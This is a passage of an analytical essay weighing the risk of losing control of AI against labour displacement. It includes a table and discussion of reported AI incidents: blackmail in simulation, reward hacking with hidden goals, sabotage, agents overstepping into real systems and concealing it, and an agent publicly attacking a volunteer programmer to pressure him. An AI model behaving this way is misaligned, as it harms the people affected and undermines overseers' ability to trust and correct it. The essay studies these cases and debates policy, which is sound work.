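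| Case | Setting | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4's blackmail | Simulation | Pursuit of its own or an assigned goal by harmful means |
| Training on coding exercises that rewarded cheating | Experiment | Reward hacking, followed by signs of hidden goals |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage | Simulation | Pursuit of a hidden goal |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Real systems | Reward hacking and overstepping |
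| Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company | Real systems | Error about what was in scope, then overstepping |
| Claude Mythos 5's malicious software | Real systems | Overstepping, with biased reasoning |
| Research model and a real company | Real systems | Error, corrected late |
| False police tip | Real website | Error or overstepping |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Overstepping |

The evidence for hidden goals comes from simulations and experiments, while the real incidents mostly involve models that went too far in trying to finish a task. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that clearer limits and better-isolated tests would prevent many incidents. But a model with a well-hidden goal would not appear in a table like this one.

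Outside staged experiments, some agents have concealed what they did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. An agent may deceive someone just to hide a shortcut, so these 25 cases are not necessarily evidence of a lasting goal. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer to try to make him reverse his rejection of its code.

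### How often models misbehave

Nobody knows how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's three original incidents occurred in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of runs, though given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Neither figure is a rate for office work, because the first includes many runs in which the model probably had no occasion to attack a real system, and the second comes from tests that made going out of bounds unusually easy.

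Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* argues that hacking tests are especially likely to cause such incidents, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and companies run them many thousands of times. Companies also switch off safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do. Anthropic calculates that the safeguards on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked all three original attacks. The incidents therefore exaggerate the danger from public products. They are better evidence about the models' inclinations, which safeguards don't change.

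Incident counts also depend on what companies look for and choose to disclose. Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in its first search and found it a month later. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Google had known since July that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but confirmed it only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Google said Gemini had ended each intrusion on its own. Irregular, the contractor that ran the Gemini test, had also run the tests in Anthropic's incidents. Several apparently separate failures may therefore reflect the weaknesses of one testing firm as well as those of the models.

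More testing would help, but showing that a serious failure is rare takes many runs. If a model fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would therefore need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to look like real use to the model. Even then, a model that did such tasks a million times a day could fail up to 100 of them on average.

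## The case for putting labour first, or treating the two as one problem

Someone can take all of these failures seriously and still think alignment shouldn't come first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks choices made now will determine whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues reject ranking the two problems because they think that replacing enough workers could make people lose control of society, even if every AI system followed instructions.

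### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest economic effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

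They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly while the other stages stay slow, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples, quoted in AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is a tool for predicting sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. They also cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours.

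On this view, job losses are no emergency either. Workers have time to adjust, and more and more of their work will consist of controlling AI. The expected harms are those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A review for Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes that the essay's case against early laws on AGI safety does not extend to laws on present harms, including labour displacement. Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against catastrophe mainly through resilience, by spreading defences across society so that it can withstand many kinds of harm. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

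The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious organisations, although the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people did not wait for an institution's approval, because starting to use a chatbot takes almost no effort.

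These figures weaken the forecast about jobs less than they seem to. A doctor can start using ChatGPT to check treatment plans within a minute, but the hospital will still employ the same number of doctors. The small effect on total employment so far is also consistent with slow adoption. The reply is much stronger when applied to loss of control. In the AI Futures scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model as soon as it is ready, so a takeover that began there would not have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise.

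Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this point for criminals and other attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, they explain that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before doing harm. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but wants the government to be able to keep dangerous systems off the market. Thompson praised their original essay but asked what would follow if it was wrong. His position is consistent, because slow job losses are not evidence that AI is safe.

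### Their response to 2026

In his July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework was correct and useful unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred. He also explained why he was not very worried about that possibility.

This exception is hard to apply. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is disputed, and a doubled pace is not obviously a discontinuity. The AI Futures Project says that its own forecasts contain no discontinuities, only smooth and extremely fast growth. Institutions need to be able to respond in time, and smooth growth can also be too fast for that.

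The attack on Hugging Face led Narayanan and Kapoor to reassess their view more substantially. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September, they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models. They also admit they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking.

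The last admission is the most important, because the original essay treated deployment as the main source of AI's risks. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests, before any customer was involved. If serious harm can start inside a laboratory, slow adoption elsewhere offers much less protection.

They also think much of their framework has held up. The misbehaving agents attracted wide attention while they were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a fair reading of the Hugging Face attack, but Google did not confirm Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked, and society can't adapt to incidents it doesn't hear about.

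Narayanan and Kapoor now want more investment in AI control, meaning safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. They expect extra money to achieve more there than in alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that it would work against much smarter AI. The two camps disagree more about how long the period of weak AGI will last than about what to do during it.

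### Acemoglu on the direction of automation

Acemoglu doesn't expect AI to transform the economy soon, which makes his sense of urgency look odd at first. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks it would affect by the average saving on those tasks:

productivity gain ≈ 4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

The 4.6% comes from assuming that about a fifth of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within the decade. He thought even 0.7% was probably too high, because early studies had looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

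Automation can hurt workers more when it saves firms only a little money. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace workers. Suppose an hour of someone's work costs $30 and software can do the same work for $28. A firm may switch to save $2, and the worker loses $30 of income. Prices barely fall, so customers have little extra money to spend on things that would employ the worker elsewhere. If the software cost $5, the worker would still lose the job, but the $25 saving could create much more demand for other work.

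Companies can also build tools that make workers better at their jobs, and Acemoglu thinks they build too few, partly because of taxes. With Andrea Manera and Restrepo, he estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%, so a firm could profit by replacing a worker with a machine that was no more productive. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that workers have historically shared in the gains from new technology only when they had enough power to insist on it. Their remedies include taxing labour and capital more equally and giving public support to technology that complements workers. They want governments to act early, because the direction of technology becomes harder to change after companies have invested in it.

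Usage data give this argument some support. People delegate more of the same writing task to Claude Code than to Anthropic's chat products, so product design seems to affect how much of the work a person keeps. But general-purpose models are difficult to steer. A model that helps one accountant may let her firm do without another, and anyone designing a subsidy for helpful AI would have to predict whether that will happen.

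The productivity estimate is also out of date. If firms could profitably automate half of the exposed tasks and save 30% on each, the same method would give a gain of 3%. That would still be far from explosive economic growth, but the method leaves out AI that speeds up research, which is what worries Christiano and the AI Futures forecasters.

Someone who ranks alignment first can accept most of Acemoglu's programme and still object to putting labour first, because a government can correct a bad tax later but may not be able to reverse a loss of control over AI. Acemoglu makes a good case for acting on labour early, but not for acting on it before alignment. His programme can go ahead alongside alignment work, because tax officials and AI researchers are mostly different people.

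### How replacing workers could weaken everyone's influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known argument that the two harms are connected. In outline, it works like this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore exert pressure by striking, refusing orders or taking their money elsewhere, as well as by voting.
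2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more roles, including making decisions. Competition pushes each organisation to use it, even if the people in charge would prefer not to.
3. As wages shrink relative to the rest of the economy, companies have less reason to cater to ordinary customers. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and can run their offices and police forces with fewer people.
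4. Ignoring the public becomes less costly, so institutions do it more. Changes in one part of society also make changes elsewhere easier. Rich automated companies can lobby for favourable laws, for example, while AI-written media make those laws seem natural.
5. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may no longer have the leverage to do so.

This could happen even if every AI system did what it was told. A bank's system could raise profits as its managers asked, and a ministry's system could cut costs as the minister asked. Each system would count as aligned, but the result could still be a society few people would have chosen.

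A government could become richer while depending less on its workers. Suppose an economy's income is 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. AI doubles total income to 200 but reduces the wage share to 20%. The government taxes all income at 25%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 160 |
| Total tax revenue | 25 | 50 |
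| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 20% |

If wages fell by a third while tax revenue doubled, the government could afford to compensate everyone. But it would have less need to, because a general strike would threaten much less of its income.

Kulveit and colleagues say this loss of influence could happen without any single transformative advance in AI and could end in an existential catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the scenario into a flowchart in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to survive. The argument would also hold without poverty, because people could live comfortably on state benefits and still have no say in whether the benefits continue.

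### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that starts from the "resource curse". Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect schools, courts and businesses, because they don't need a productive population to fund themselves. Drago and Laine fear that AI will give governments and companies the same independence from ordinary people. They expect firms to replace entry-level staff first, then move up the hierarchy. The weak hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI looks like the beginning of that pattern, though other causes could explain it.

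The two accounts differ about who ends up in charge. In *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful people keep control of AI and stop investing in everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the powerful could lose control, because any leader who let human preferences slow an organisation down would fall behind competitors. The difference affects what alignment can achieve. Perfectly obedient AI could make the intelligence curse worse by giving a small group a workforce that never refuses an order. Drago and Laine therefore want work against catastrophic risks to be combined with wider access to AI and stronger democratic institutions.

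There are good reasons to doubt that institutions depend on labour as heavily as both accounts suggest. Many governments pay generous pensions to people who will never work again, because pensioners vote and most voters think it is right. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy with excellent public services. Drago and Laine reply that Norway's institutions were strong before it found oil. That implies countries with good institutions can avoid the curse, which is a weaker and more plausible claim than that the curse is likely everywhere.

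*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption seems doubtful. Voters who were losing their jobs could tax AI companies or block new data centres years before they lost their political power. Falling wages would also leave many companies with fewer customers. People with access to the same AI systems might even use them to organise and to monitor their governments.

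The argument also depends on AI that can replace most human labour, including the police and the civil service, and weak AGI can't do that. In the late 2020s, the early steps could begin in some occupations, but the rest of the process would still be speculative.

Even a small chance that job losses lead to permanent disempowerment would affect how the two harms compare. The earlier calculation put temporary job losses at 0.5 world-years and a permanent loss of control at 50. Suppose that mass job losses also have a probability q of causing an equally bad and permanent loss of human influence. The probability at which an AI takeover becomes the larger expected harm is then

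p\* = (0.5 + 50q) / 50 = 1% + q

Nobody has a well-founded estimate of q. The threshold rises from 1% to 3% if q is 2%, and to 16% if q is 15%. The 16% figure is just above Christiano's September estimate for catastrophic loss of control within three years. Someone who found gradual disempowerment as likely as takeover would have no reason to put labour policy second.

The two problems would be distinct even if they shared a cause, because they need different remedies. Worker retraining and taxes can't stop a model from sabotaging research, and removing deception from every model wouldn't change the distribution of income.

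### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Critics of the AI industry often say that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how concerned they were about various risks.

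Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and job losses. In every experimental condition, participants were much more concerned about these harms than about human extinction.

The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small distraction effect. An even split would have put roughly 1,000 people in each group of each experiment, giving a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations on a difference between two groups. But the experiments measured only what people said just after reading headlines. Parliamentary time is limited, so work on one bill can displace work on another even if people can easily worry about both issues. The results therefore rule out a simple version of the distraction argument but leave the political version open.

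AI researchers also tend to hold both concerns. In the AI Impacts survey from December 2024, the share of respondents seriously concerned about inequality and the share seriously concerned about an AI with badly set goals add up to about 116%, so at least about 16% were worried about both, and the true overlap was probably larger. The public seems more worried about jobs than specialists are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of US adults were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of AI experts.

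News coverage may work differently from public opinion. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the attention given to Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. According to Prospect, journalists assumed that the people who build AI must know best, and they ignored critics or put them in what the linguist Emily Bender calls the "sceptics box". The complaint is about whose expertise counts, which Hoes and Gilardi did not test. It has some force, though the warnings could be right even if reporters accepted them too easily.

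### Laws and proposals

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the two problems in separate bills. The table compares some of the main US measures and ideas.

| Measure | Main concern | What it would use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026: large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Developers' safety staff and a state emergency office |
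| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in September 2025: federal testing of advanced systems | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Technical staff at the Department of Energy |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, proposed in November 2025: large employers report layoffs caused by AI | Jobs | Employers' personnel records and the Department of Labor |
| More equal taxes on labour and software | Jobs | Tax revenue or higher taxes on business |
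| Slower development of frontier models | Both | Lost or delayed benefits from AI |

Senator Josh Hawley sponsored both proposed acts, each with a different Democrat, so a politician interested in one problem can also work on the other. Concern about dangerous systems went further in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions bipartisan legislation that could let the government shut such systems down, and a call by leading scientists for a new international body to contain AI risks.

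Alignment and labour policies hardly compete for money, because their costs are so different. Employing 500 technical evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year, while retraining a million workers at $10,000 each would cost $10 billion. Cancelling the evaluation programme would pay for retraining only 20,000 of those workers. The policies are more likely to compete for lawmakers' time and for political capital, since a government that has just fought the AI industry over safety rules may be reluctant to fight it again over taxes.

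Some measures could serve both aims. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes work on technologies that help society withstand and recover from AI disruption. Better data on how companies use AI internally would help both economists and safety researchers. Slower development would give workers and alignment researchers more time, though it would also delay any benefits.

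The sharpest conflict is over who gets to use powerful AI. Restricting the best models to a few companies and government agencies could reduce catastrophic risk, but it would concentrate the power that Drago and Laine want to spread. Kapoor and Narayanan object for a different reason. They point out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and was feasible only because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas rivals can match a leading AI model within months. If they are right, the restrictions would keep AI from ordinary workers for longer than from hostile governments.
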